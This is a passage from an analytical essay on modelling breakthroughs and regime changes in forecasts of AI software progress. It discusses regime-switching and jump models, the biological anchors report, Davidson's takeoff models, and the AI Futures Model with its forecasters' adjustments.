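where Z(t) is the state in quarter t and μ is the average growth in that state. The next state depends only on the present one, through fixed transition probabilities, which makes the sequence of states a Markov chain.

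Using data from the early 1950s to 1984, Hamilton estimated growth of about 1.2 percent a quarter in one state and −0.4 percent in the other. The growing state had about a 90 percent chance of continuing into the next quarter and the shrinking state about 75 percent, so the two states lasted 10.5 and 4.1 quarters on average. Hamilton could estimate these numbers because the economy had entered and left recession several times.

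His method also calculates the probability of each state from the growth observed so far. In the running example, suppose a switch to 2 OOM a year can happen only at the start of a year, with probability 3 percent, and yearly noise is 0.39 OOM, the figure extrapolated earlier from Farmer and Lafond. If efficiency then rises by 1.5 OOM in a year, the probability that the fast regime has begun rises from 3 to 27 percent. A second such year raises it to 83 percent. A forecaster may therefore need two years of exceptional growth to recognize the fast regime, which takes only two years to reach the goal.

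Regimes in Hamilton's model can also end. If the fast regime in the example lasted two years on average before growth returned to 0.5 OOM a year, the chance of arrival within four years would fall from 7.7 percent to about 4 percent. Efficiency gains from the fast regime persist after it ends, so a very short and very fast regime is nearly the same as a jump.

Assuming that AI software progress alternates between two known states is doubtful, since the next regime may be unlike any earlier one. Hashem Pesaran, Davide Pettenuzzo and Allan Timmermann allowed for this in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (2006). In their model, each regime's parameters are drawn from a common distribution estimated from past regimes. Forecasts then include the chance of new breaks, with sizes and spacing similar to those of past breaks. The method predicted new data on US Treasury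 bill interest rates better than a range of alternatives.

Gary Koop and Simon Potter's *Estimation and Forecasting in Models with Multiple Breaks* (2007) also treats the number of past breaks as unknown. Its model gives the length of each regime a Poisson distribution, and similarly estimates typical lengths and growth rates across regimes. If the average length is known, a regime becomes more likely to end as it ages, whereas under a constant hazard its age makes no difference. Koop and Potter tested the approach on US growth and inflation.

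These methods need several completed regimes, and AI software has one or two at most. Suppose a forecaster has seen two regimes, the second twice as fast as the first, and treats the logarithms of their rates as draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. With no other prior information, the 90 percent interval for the next rate runs from 1/44 of their geometric mean to 44 times that mean. Seven regimes with the same spread would reduce the factor from 44 to 2.8. The spacing of breaks is even harder to estimate, because two regimes contain only one break and the second regime hasn't ended. With AI data, a hierarchical model's forecasts would therefore mostly reflect its author's choice of prior.

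### The biological anchors report

The best-known AI forecast built as a static mixture is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). It estimates how much computation it would take, with 2020 methods, to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The mixture has six hypotheses, with estimates based on the human brain, the genome or evolution, and a seventh component for the possibility that all six estimates are too low.

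Three of the hypotheses assume a roughly brain-sized neural network and differ in the "effective horizon", which is how long the system must act before it learns whether it did well. Each hypothesis has its own rate of algorithmic progress and a cap on the total gain.

| Hypothesis | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight | Requirement halves every | Cap on gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation in one human childhood | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 2 OOM |
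| Neural network, horizon of seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% | 3 years | 2 OOM |
| As many parameters as bytes in the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 years | 3 OOM |
| Neural network, horizon of hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 years | 3 OOM |
| Neural network, horizon of months or years | 10^38 | 15% | 2 years | 4 OOM |
| Computation over all of evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years | 5 OOM |
| More than any of these | not specified | 10% | not specified | not specified |

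The halving times correspond to only 0.09 to 0.15 OOM a year. Cotra started from a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow test but not for a transformative system that nobody has built. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) quotes her admitting that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

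Cotra distinguished this incremental progress from "breakthrough" progress, which takes training a transformative model from "astronomically large" or "impossible" difficulty to "broadly feasible". Her definition is about whether a task is possible at all, so it doesn't give a breakthrough a size in OOM. If no amount of computation would have worked before, the efficiency gain is undefined. A forecaster can still use the definition for a scenario with its own weight or hazard rate.

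Beliefs about unforeseen methods affected the weights Cotra gave each hypothesis. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), she explained that she gave the childhood hypothesis little weight partly because it would require a real break from how machine learning works, with little time for one to happen. According to passages quoted in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, she also meant each hypothesis to cover a broad space of unknown methods of similar difficulty, while the model assumed "business-as-usual" trends in algorithms, spending and prices. The possibility of a new method therefore affects the forecast's estimate of how much computation is needed, separately from any change in the trends.

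A fixed weight is an awkward way to represent a regime change that needs time. If a method that needs little compute depends on a discovery, it should have little probability in the first few years and more in later decades. Similarly, Cotra expected the model as a whole to overestimate the chance of TAI in the very short term, around 2025, because data, testing or regulation could hold developers back. She expected it to underestimate the chance in the long term, around 2075, because by then researchers would probably have found an entirely different path.

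The 10 percent probability that requirements exceed the evolution hypothesis has the opposite effect on the forecast from a breakthrough. Cotra considered 25 percent defensible but could not see how anyone could defend 50 percent or more, partly because AI had already learned vision and motor control with far less computation than evolution used.

Epoch AI gives the model's output as about 8 percent for TAI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. If the infeasible component, which lies above all the anchors, contributes nothing this century, raising its weight from 10 to 25 percent and shrinking the others in proportion lowers these probabilities to about 7, 39 and 65 percent. To add a chance of breakthrough, the forecaster would also need a hazard rate for moving from the infeasible component to a feasible one. At 1 percent a year, 26 percent of the infeasible futures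 would make that move within thirty years. With the original 10 percent weight, this would add at most 2.6 percentage points to the forecast for 2050.

So far, the trend component has caused most of the error. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the assumed growth in effective compute, 3.6 times a year, with the observed growth, 10.7 times a year. Growing by 12 orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the assumed rate and 12 at the observed rate. The largest discrepancy was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra estimated at about 30 percent a year but was 200 percent in later data. Adding a breakthrough scenario could have widened the early tail, but it would not have corrected the slope in the other scenarios.

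The same structure can produce much later dates. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* ran the model with the median inputs of participants in a forecasting tournament and got a median near 2090. Cotra's median was 2050 in 2020 and 2040 in 2022. Most of the difference came from two assumptions about how the trend continues: slower growth in spending and slower falls in the price of computation.

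### Whether a new paradigm could come first

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the requirements of existing methods are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because developers will probably build it some other way. If AGI came in 2040, he expected developers to use a method that nobody had yet worked out. He also doubted that the existing approach could succeed at all. He guessed that the exact GPT design, scaled up and trained with the methods of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. If so, an estimate of how much computation that design needs to reach AGI would be irrelevant.

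Part of the argument does not depend on the old approach failing. People keep looking for better methods, so if deep learning would pay off only in the 2050s, somebody may find a new paradigm before then. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that timelines are shorter either because deep learning works quickly or because something else replaces it.

Such paths compete, so a mixture that treats them as mutually exclusive misses the effect. The arrival date is the earlier of the two:

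P(T ≤ t) = 1 − (1 − A(t)) × (1 − B(t)),

where A(t) is the chance that the existing approach succeeds by year t and B(t) the chance that a new one does, assuming independence. Take Epoch AI's figures for A and an illustrative 1 percent yearly hazard, starting in 2020, that a new path delivers TAI. The probability rises from 8 to 17 percent for 2030, from 47 to 61 percent for 2050 and from 78 to 90 percent for 2100. A small hazard therefore has its largest proportional effect on the early tail.

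Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, replied in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the date when developers can afford one brute-force route to TAI is a soft upper bound, because somebody may well have used that route or a cheaper one by then. He agreed that TAI would almost certainly not be developed in the way the report models, and that a breakthrough in algorithms, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, could make it arrive much sooner.

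The bound holds only if the brute-force route works. Karnofsky thought something not too far from the GPT design probably would work, given enough computation and decades of further innovation, while Yudkowsky thought it probably would not. If it cannot work, the formula reduces to B(t), and the forecast depends only on the hazard of a new path. A forecast made in 2020 with a median of 2040 would then require a hazard of about 3.5 percent a year.

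Karnofsky objected that Yudkowsky gave no argument for expecting an entirely different path so soon. He noted that deep learning had been the main source of AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and that the more frequent changes of approach before 2012 probably reflected slower progress. He saw no particular reason to expect a new paradigm within fifteen years. His own probabilities were at least 10 percent for TAI by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and two thirds by 2100.

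That reply supports a low hazard, but a decade of dominance is weak evidence about the next three decades. Under the Jeffreys prior used earlier for jumps, the average hazard after ten years without a new paradigm is still 5 percent a year. That is the hazard of any new paradigm, though, and most new paradigms may not deliver TAI quickly. The two sides disagree as much about whether a new paradigm would deliver TAI quickly as about how likely a new paradigm is.

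Events since then seem to support Yudkowsky's conclusion that AI would come sooner than the report's median, but they have not settled his argument about paradigms. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds no paradigm shift of the kind he described up to 2026, and finds the arrival of reasoning models around 2024 too small a change to qualify. Systems have gone far beyond GPT-4, but developers changed the training methods as well as the scale, so this progress does not test his claim about the exact GPT design.

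### Choosing and testing the weights

Forecasters can get weights from base rates, from how well each scenario fits recent data, or from judgment. Cotra relied mainly on judgment and told Filan that assigning the weights was the "most subjective and fraught part". Most of the criticism she received was about the weights. As a check, she gave all six hypotheses equal weight. The median and the probability of TAI within thirty years hardly changed, but the probabilities for five and ten years changed considerably. A stable median therefore doesn't show that the short-term probabilities, which matter most for breakthrough risk, are also stable.

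Cotra also used the absence of TAI as evidence. She reasoned that if a training run the size of AlphaStar's were enough, some company would already have built TAI, since AlphaStar, a game-playing system, cost only about a million dollars to train. She set the probability that TAI would take less than 10^23 FLOP to about zero and reduced the probability between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP. This removed about 30 percent of the probability under the childhood hypothesis, 10 percent under the short-horizon one and less than 5 percent under each of the others.

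By Bayes' rule, each weight should then shrink in proportion to the probability its hypothesis gave to what happened:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability of the evidence under that scenario.

If two hypotheses start with equal weights and the evidence rules out 30 percent of the first one's probability and none of the second's, the first still has a weight of 41 percent, so several years without TAI can leave most of the disagreement in place.

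The final outcome is also a weak test. Suppose one forecaster gives a fast regime a 10 percent probability and another gives it 25 percent. If the regime never arrives, the evidence favors the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.2 (0.90 / 0.75). Telling the two probabilities apart with a 5 percent chance of error in each direction would take about 65 independent cases, and AI software provides one. Forecasters can test scenarios sooner if each one implies something about next year's growth, but a switching model predicts ordinary growth until the switch.

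The choice of scenarios matters as well as their weights. Cotra thought that before her report, people's timelines were artificially split between "any day now" and about seventy years away. A mixture of a few narrow scenarios can reproduce this split. In the running example, scenarios with fixed rates of 2, 0.5 and 0.1 OOM a year allow arrival only after exactly 2, 8 or 40 years. Giving each scenario its own range of rates allows arrival at times in between.

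### Counting the same risk twice

The weights of a mixture must add up to 1, which makes sense only if the scenarios exclude one another. Suppose a forecaster gives a weight of 10 percent each to scenarios labeled "new paradigm", "algorithmic breakthrough" and "unexpectedly fast progress". If all three labels describe the same event, its probability is 10 percent, but the model gives it a total weight of 30 percent. If they describe independent events, the chance of at least one is about 27 percent.

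Double counting can also happen between different parts of a model. The lognormal prior on the rate gave a 5 percent chance of arrival within four years, and the 3 percent hazard of a fast regime alone gives 7.7 percent. Together they give about 12 percent. This total is correct if the prior covers errors in measuring today's trend and the hazard covers later changes to it. But if the forecaster widened the prior because the trend might change, the same possibility is in the model twice.

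Anyone who extends the biological anchors report runs this risk. Its hypotheses already include unknown methods of similar difficulty, so the 1 percent hazard of a new path in the calculation above partly double-counts them. As with jumps, there is a further overlap if the historical trend includes an earlier acceleration. In that case, a forecaster who expects more accelerations should start from the current regime's growth rate instead of the long-run average.

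Defining scenarios by measurable outcomes removes much of the overlap. For example, the forecaster could define a fast regime as average growth above 1 OOM a year for two consecutive years, a stall as average growth below 0.25 OOMs a year, and trend continuation as anything between. To keep the scenarios exclusive over a longer period, the forecaster can classify each future by its first departure from the trend. A new paradigm, cheaper experiments and help from AI systems would then be possible causes of the fast regime, and the forecaster would combine them into a single hazard before adding it to the model.

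## Breakthroughs in models where AI speeds up its own research

Once AI systems do much of the research on AI, research effort depends on earlier research results, which a constant hazard rate doesn't account for. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which speeds up the next discovery. But each discovery also uses up one of the easier ideas, which delays the next one, so a forecaster has to decide which effect is larger.

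### A jump rate that depends on past progress

In the basic jump model, jumps arrive at a constant rate λ. A version with both effects is

λ(t) = λ0 × E^p × 10^(−qX),

where λ0 is today's rate, E is research labor relative to today, and X is the gain in log efficiency so far, in OOM. The exponent p measures how strongly extra labor raises the rate. It is normally below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work and share a limited supply of computation. With p = 0.3, doubling the labor raises the rate by 23 percent. The exponent q measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

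While humans do the research, E depends on hiring. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, labor is proportional to software efficiency, so E is a constant times 10^X, and the jump rate is proportional to

10^((p − q)X).

When p is larger than q, each gain raises the chance of another. When q is larger, each gain lowers it.

An early jump can also bring automation forward. In the running example, suppose that AI takes over research once efficiency has risen by 2 of the required 4 OOM, and that the smooth drift and the jump rate then both increase eightfold. The compensated jump model starts with a drift of 0.45 OOM a year and an average of one jump every twenty years. Without jumps, automation comes after 4.4 years and the goal is reached after 5.0. A 1 OOM jump in the first year brings automation forward to 2.2 years from now. Over the following 2.2 years, the expected number of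 further jumps is 0.89 instead of 0.11.

Under these assumptions, the chance of reaching the goal within four years rises from 2.5 to about 11 percent. Most of the increase occurs because automation cuts the arrival time without jumps from 8.9 to 5.0 years. A model with a steady drift of 0.8 OOM a year, which also takes five years without jumps, gives 8.8 percent. The remaining two or three points depend on when jumps occur. A jump of 1 OOM before automation saves 2.2 years of slow progress, compared with 1.25 years under the steady drift. After automation, the same jump would save only about three months.

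### A continuous path to full automation

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, built for Open Philanthropy in 2023, includes the feedback from automation but has no jumps. It estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to 100 percent. Davidson's "effective FLOP gap" is the extra effective compute needed to train an AI that can automate 100 percent of these tasks, compared with one that can automate 20 percent. His best guess is 4 orders of magnitude, and he considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible.

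As AI automates more tasks, research on software and chips speeds up, so developers cross the gap faster. Under Davidson's best-guess inputs, crossing it takes about 12 years with human investment alone and about 5 with automation. When he drew the inputs at random, the median was about 3 years, with a 10 percent chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10 percent chance of more than 12.5.

A large gain could enter this model through the equation for software progress, but Davidson assumes there that capabilities improve continuously with research effort, and the framework leaves out new paradigms. The transitions of less than a year come mainly from small gaps, which developers can cross quickly by devoting a larger share of the world's AI chips to one training run, and partly from heavy automation of AI research before the crossing begins. When the gap is small, capability rises steeply with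 effective compute, so ordinary progress has large effects. A breakthrough would raise effective compute itself, and could also make the crossing start earlier.

Davidson then adjusted the results using his own judgment. He lowered the 10th percentile from 0.8 to 0.3 years and raised the 90th from 12.5 to 20, while the median stayed near 3. His reasons included kinds of discontinuous progress that a small gap can't represent, and delays in training and deploying AI. Breakthroughs therefore affected his final forecast, but the model has no parameter that another forecaster could use to change the probability of a breakthrough.

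### Drawing gains one experiment at a time

AI 2027 is a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems soon automate AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who wrote its research supplement, estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next, then shortened those times to allow for help from AI. A breakthrough can enter their method only as an unusually short time between two milestones.

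A more detailed simulation for the same project comes closer to a jump process. According to *Pseudocode for the model*, it starts with a pool of 10,000 candidate experiments. It draws each experiment's design, programming, running and analysis times, and its expected multiplier for algorithmic efficiency, from lognormal distributions. Ten research teams choose from the pool, and each runs at most three experiments at once. A team with "taste" T looks at T randomly chosen experiments and picks the one with the highest multiplier per week of serial work (work that has to happen in sequence).

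When a team finishes analyzing an experiment, the simulation multiplies total efficiency by that experiment's multiplier, so the gains add up in orders of magnitude (OOM). Higher effective compute then shortens every stage of an experiment except its running time. Teams therefore complete more experiments a year and find any large gains in the pool sooner. The arrival rate of breakthroughs thus depends on effort, although the simulation has no separate hazard for them.

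The size of the largest gains depends on the spread of the multipliers. A lognormal multiplier is normally distributed in OOM, with a thinner tail than the exponential jumps in the running example. The largest of 10,000 normal draws is typically about 3.9 standard deviations above the average. If the standard deviation were 0.1 OOM, the best experiment in the pool would beat the average one by about 0.4 OOM. A lead of 1 OOM would require a standard deviation of about 0.26. The pseudocode doesn't specify the standard deviation, and its constants are set so that the median run without automation looks reasonable. That fixes the usual pace of progress but barely constrains the chance of a very large gain.

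The selection rule, as written, also works against slow breakthroughs. An experiment that improves efficiency by 2 percent after one week of serial work scores 1.02. One that improves it tenfold after twelve weeks scores 10/12, or 0.83, so a team choosing between them would pick the 2 percent gain. Ranking experiments by the logarithm of the multiplier per week would reverse the choice.

Multiplying all the gains together overstates total progress if the methods overlap, as they did in the ablation experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Working notes in *Pseudocode for the model* mention that a new method might partly or fully replace an older one, but the simulation as described does not include this.

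### Fast progress without a jump

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from the moment when AI fully automates AI research. They define this as being able to replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The number of chips stays fixed. Their equation has the same form as the jump rate above, but it describes the speed of smooth progress:

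growth rate of S ∝ L^p × S^(−p/r),

where S is the level of software and L is cognitive labor. They measure software by how much useful research labor it provides on a given number of chips, so L is proportional to S. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the previous one. The parameter r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labor doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, which is the same as p being larger than q in the jump formula.

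With the central values of 0.3 for p and 1.2 for r, each doubling at first takes about 3 percent less time than the one before. With r at 3.6, it would take 14 percent less time, and with r at 0.4, 37 percent more. The model also lowers r with every doubling until r reaches zero, when software can improve no further.

The estimate of r starts from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden raised this to 2.8 because efficient training also gives access to more capable models, and then to 4 to include improvements made after the main training. They then lowered it to 3 because computation for experiments would no longer grow, to 1.7 because researchers would have no new scale of hardware to exploit, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen over time. Each adjustment is larger than the difference between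 1.2 and 1, the value above which progress would accelerate, so the evidence barely determines whether it would.

Their simulation therefore draws r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The initial speed-up in software progress ranges from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, and p ranges from 0.15 to 0.6. All three priors are log-uniform, so a speed-up between 2 and 4, for example, is as likely as one between 16 and 32.

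The distance to the efficiency limit is uniformly distributed between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (OOM). Davidson and Houlden put the efficiency of human learning 2 to 6 OOM above that of the first fully automating systems, and the limit another 4 to 10 OOM above human learning. They call the second figure largely guesswork. It includes gains from better training data and from learning rules that a biological brain can't use.

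They report the results in years of overall AI progress. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, and they attribute half of recent progress to software. Three years of overall progress therefore equal about three orders of magnitude of effective compute, or six years of software progress at the old rate. The table compares their results with a simpler calculation that uses only the prior on the initial speed-up and assumes a constant pace and no limit.

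| Progress compressed | Speed-up needed at a constant pace | Chance from the initial speed-up alone | Davidson and Houlden's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years into 1 year | 6 times | 60% | 57% |
| 10 years into 1 year | 20 times | 17% | 18% |
| 3 years into 4 months | 18 times | 21% | 41% |
| 10 years into 4 months | 60 times | 0% | 12% |

The prior on the initial speed-up alone produces almost the same one-year probabilities as the full model. The full model gives higher four-month probabilities because r is well above 1 in some runs, so progress keeps accelerating. None of the runs depends on an exceptional idea. For example, an eightfold speed-up of the running example's trend would increase efficiency by 4 OOM a year, 3.5 OOM above trend. That would count as a breakthrough by the one-year definition, even though it would consist entirely of ordinary improvements arriving quickly.

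All these probabilities assume that full automation has already happened and that nobody pauses the research. A timeline forecast therefore first needs an estimate of when automation will arrive. It should not include a separate fast regime for "AI-driven research", because the speed-up already covers it.

The priors are bounded, so no run starts with a speed-up above 32. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their smooth trends understate both tails, because the trends leave out the possibility that superhuman AI finds a radically new paradigm and the possibility that the current paradigm stops producing gains soon after automation. They think compressing thirty years of progress into one would take about 30 orders of magnitude of further efficiency gains or, more plausibly, a new paradigm.

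When software improves by 4 OOM a year, a jump of 1 OOM immediately saves only three months. A new paradigm could matter much more by raising the limit on software, because r would then fall more slowly and progress could accelerate for longer. A forecaster who wants to add paradigm shifts to this model should therefore let them change r and the software limit, as well as the level of software.

### Research taste and accelerating time horizons

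The AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, covers the years before and after automation. Its first main milestone is the automated coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The original model extrapolated METR's time horizons, the lengths of coding tasks that AI can complete, to estimate the effective compute needed to reach this milestone.

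In most of the model's simulations, each doubling of the time horizon requires less additional effective compute than the last. If effective compute grows steadily, the horizon then grows faster than exponentially. Suppose the next doubling takes 5.5 months, Lifland's median estimate in December 2025, and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last. The horizon would become infinite after 55 months (5.5 / 0.1). Lifland and Kokotajlo defend this shape by arguing that AI will eventually outperform humans on tasks of any length, which a finite horizon can't represent.

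With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, replacing the accelerating curve with ordinary exponential growth delayed the forecast arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. An accelerating curve can thus produce an early arrival that looks like the result of a breakthrough. Kokotajlo noted that the move to unlimited horizons could instead be a sudden shift at an unknown date. The probability that it has happened would then still rise smoothly over time, as it does with a hazard rate.

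In the AI Futures Model, AI automates coding and then research taste, the ability to choose good directions and experiments and to learn from the results. Research effort is the product of taste and experimental throughput, and software progress slows as ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's inputs, the best human researchers get about 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. Better taste raises the average rate of progress in the model. No single experiment makes efficiency jump, even though better taste could in principle lead to rare, large gains sooner, as it does in the pool of 10,000 experiments.

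Even so, improvements in taste can be enough for progress to accelerate without more chips or better coding. This happened in 38 percent of the simulations with Lifland's inputs. But in the median case, with only taste improving, each doubling of research speed took 20 percent longer than the last.

Each simulation uses parameters drawn once at the start, so much of the early tail comes from favorable draws, as with a prior on a constant growth rate. Some of the draws are also correlated, so a forecaster who sampled all the parameters independently would underestimate how often early automation leads to a very fast takeoff. The feedback from taste was at least as strong as the median feedback in the AI 2027 model in 17 percent of all simulations, but in about 35 percent of those that reached a superhuman coder (a more demanding version of the automated coder) in 2027.

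The model has no explicit term for a new paradigm. When Kokotajlo presented it, he asked whether forecasters should model new paradigms as "a % chance per year of changing the slope", and left the question open. He also expected paradigm shifts to begin soon after automation had greatly accelerated research. That expectation amounts to a hazard rate that rises with effort, but the model's equations do not include it.

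The 2026 updates changed the evidence for the trend more than its form. In the first quarter, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, according to AI Futures Project, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead added two alternatives to the time-horizon method. One extrapolates AI company revenue, and the other extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Each forecaster uses a weighted mixture of the three methods.

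In the simple version of the uplift method, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 times, the doubling time at 5 months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20 times. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found mildly encouraging. But all three extend smooth trends, so their agreement provides little evidence about the chance of a breakthrough.

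The August version also simulates the training run needed to use software improvements, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The same delay would apply to a breakthrough that requires a new model. None of the changes AI Futures Project describes adds a hazard rate for a new paradigm.

### Adjustments outside the model

Lifland and Kokotajlo did not treat the model's output as their final forecast. The table gives Lifland's December 2025 adjustments. In it, "superintelligence" means AI that is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

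| Quantity | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of the automated coder | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| 90th percentile of that date | 2062 | 2085 |
| Automated coder to superintelligence within 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Automated coder to superintelligence within 3 years | 43% | 60% |

He moved the dates later mainly because of unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. The median moved by less than two years and the 90th percentile by 23, so the adjustment mostly lengthened the late tail. He made his takeoff forecast faster than the model's because the model leaves out automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. This added 17 percentage points to the chance of superintelligence within three years, but only 4 to the chance within one. Breakthroughs were not among the main reasons he gave for either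 change.

A forecaster can translate such an adjustment into a hazard. The model put 74 percent of futures outside the one-year takeoff, and Lifland's change lowered that share to 70 percent. A hazard of about 5.6 percent a year for some event that guaranteed superintelligence within the year would have the same effect. Stating the adjustment this way would let other forecasters check whether it already includes a breakthrough before they add one.

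Kokotajlo pushed the model's dates back by one year and widened the forecast in both directions. He gave about 9 percent to extreme acceleration by the end of 2026 and 6 percent to there still being no AGI in 2050. Halstead's adjustments in August 2026 were more explicit, so anyone can rerun them with different numbers. He capped the time from the automated coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Each simulation had an equal chance of a cap of two, five or ten years, or no cap. He also applied a minimum of six months to a quarter of the simulations, to allow for unknown bottlenecks. This minimum removes exactly a quarter of the probability that the model gave to takeoffs shorter than six months.

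Judgment can improve a forecast, but there is little evidence about how often it does. The earlier AI 2027 model's output for the superhuman coder was December 2028, while Lifland's own median was 2030. In December 2025 he thought his own date looked better. In the first quarter of 2026 he moved his forecast for the automated coder earlier, by roughly as much as Kokotajlo did. Neither milestone had arrived, so these comparisons only show how his views changed.

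### Whether scarce computation limits large discoveries

A company with a thousand times more AI researchers and the same number of chips can't run a thousand times more experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, automation would increase the arrival rate of breakthroughs by a much smaller factor than it increases research labor.

The size of this effect depends on how well labor can replace computation, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1, so enough extra labor can always make up for a shortage of chips. The AI Futures Model's central value is about 0.87. With any elasticity below 1, research speed approaches a ceiling however much labor the developer adds.

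The speedup depends heavily on how easily labor can substitute for computation, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose labor rises 900-fold while computation stays fixed, the two inputs start with equal weight, and nothing is lost to duplicated work. Research then speeds up 30-fold with an elasticity of 1, about 13-fold with 0.87, and 2-fold with 0.5. For unlimited coding labor, the AI Futures Model's 90 percent range runs from a 2-fold to a 201-fold increase in the pace of research.

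There is little direct evidence. In interviews for AI 2027, researchers guessed that they would make progress 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of their computation. An extrapolation from that guess, combined with other assumptions, implies that full automation would speed up software progress about 21-fold. But the guess was about a modest shortage for human researchers, and it may not hold when each researcher has hundreds of times less computation.

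Limited compute may hold back large discoveries more than small ones, because some methods, possibly including the transformer, show their full advantage only in large training runs. Davidson and Houlden reply that software has kept progressing even though developers can run no more of the most important experiments than before. They take these experiments to be about the size of a frontier training run, which has grown along with budgets. But they accept that new scales of hardware gave researchers new opportunities, and they make their largest reduction in r, from 3 to 1.7, to account for losing them.

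Lifland replies that developers with vast amounts of AI labor could move to research that depends more on thinking and less on experiments. The AI 2027 estimates also counted gains from smaller experiments, better choices of what to test and less wasted computation. These are good reasons to expect more candidate ideas from each chip, but weaker reasons to expect more confirmed breakthroughs, since a developer still has to test a promising method at the scale where it will be used.

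A forecaster can represent this difference by using a smaller p for jumps than for ordinary progress. If labor grew 900-fold entirely through parallel copies, the jump rate would rise 7.7-fold with p at 0.3 but only 2-fold with p at 0.1. In the running example's jump model, this would mean one jump every 2.6 years with the larger p and one every ten years with the smaller p.

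## How far each term moves the tails

The table applies each method to the running example, with 4 OOM to gain and a trend of 0.5 OOM a year. Jumps come once every twenty years on average, and their sizes are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 OOM. The last two rows combine the lognormal prior on the slope with these jumps.

| Model | Within 2 years | Within 4 years | After more than 14 years |
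|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed slope with yearly noise | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Uncertain slope, lognormal | 0.05% | 5% | 9% |
| Uncertain slope, Student-t | 0.9% | 5% | 8% |
| Jumps, full trend | 0.5% | 3.0% | 0 |
| Jumps, compensated | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0 |
| 3% yearly hazard of 2 OOM a year | 0 | 7.7% | 0 |
| 3% yearly hazard of 0.1 OOM a year | 0 | 0 | 17.7% |
| Lognormal slope plus jumps, full trend | 0.7% | 8.7% | 6% |
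| Lognormal slope plus jumps, compensated | 0.7% | 7.2% | 12% |

Most of these percentages depend on illustrative parameters, so they don't show which method matters most in general. Many of the zeros are more robust because they come from the model's structure. A fast regime needs time to cover the distance, and upward jumps never cause delay. A forecaster who adds only one term may therefore unintentionally leave one tail empty.

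The choice of term also depends on which arrival date matters. For arrival within four years, all the terms that can speed up progress give a probability between 2.5 and 8 percent. For arrival within two years, jumps and the Student-t slope give at least ten times the probability that the lognormal slope does, and the switching model gives a probability of zero.

### Combining an uncertain slope with jumps

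Suppose the slope follows the lognormal prior and jumps come on top of the full trend. With a slope of g, the trend supplies 4g OOM in four years, so jumps must supply the other 4 − 4g. The forecaster calculates the chance of this for each possible slope and averages over the prior:

P(T ≤ 4) = average over g of P(jumps in 4 years ≥ 4 − 4g).

The result is 8.7 percent, more than the 8 percent from adding the two separate figures. Slopes of at least 1 OOM a year reach the goal without a jump and contribute 5 percentage points. Jumps contribute the other 3.7 points, compared with 3.0 when the slope is known to be 0.5 OOM a year.

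Jumps contribute more when the trend is fast, because it leaves a smaller gap for them to close. At 0.5 OOM a year, 2 OOM remain after four years, and 13.5 percent of jumps are at least that large. At 0.75, 1 OOM remains, and 37 percent of jumps are large enough. The chance that jumps close the gap within four years is 1.2 percent at a slope of 0.25, 3.0 percent at 0.5 and 7.3 percent at 0.75. The probabilities at 0.25 and 0.75 average 4.3 percent, which is higher than the 3.0 percent at their average slope of 0.5, because raising the slope by 0.25 changes the probability more than lowering it by 0.25 does.

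Compensation lowers every slope by 0.05 OOM a year, which reduces the chance of arrival within four years to 7.2 percent. Compensation has a larger effect on the late tail. The uncertain slope alone gives a 9 percent chance of waiting more than 14 years. Adding jumps to the full trend cuts this to 6 percent, while adding them with compensation raises it to 12 percent, because about half of all futures have no jump in 14 years to make up for the lower slope. Counting past jumps twice makes the forecast too optimistic, overstating the chance of early arrival and understating the chance of a long wait.

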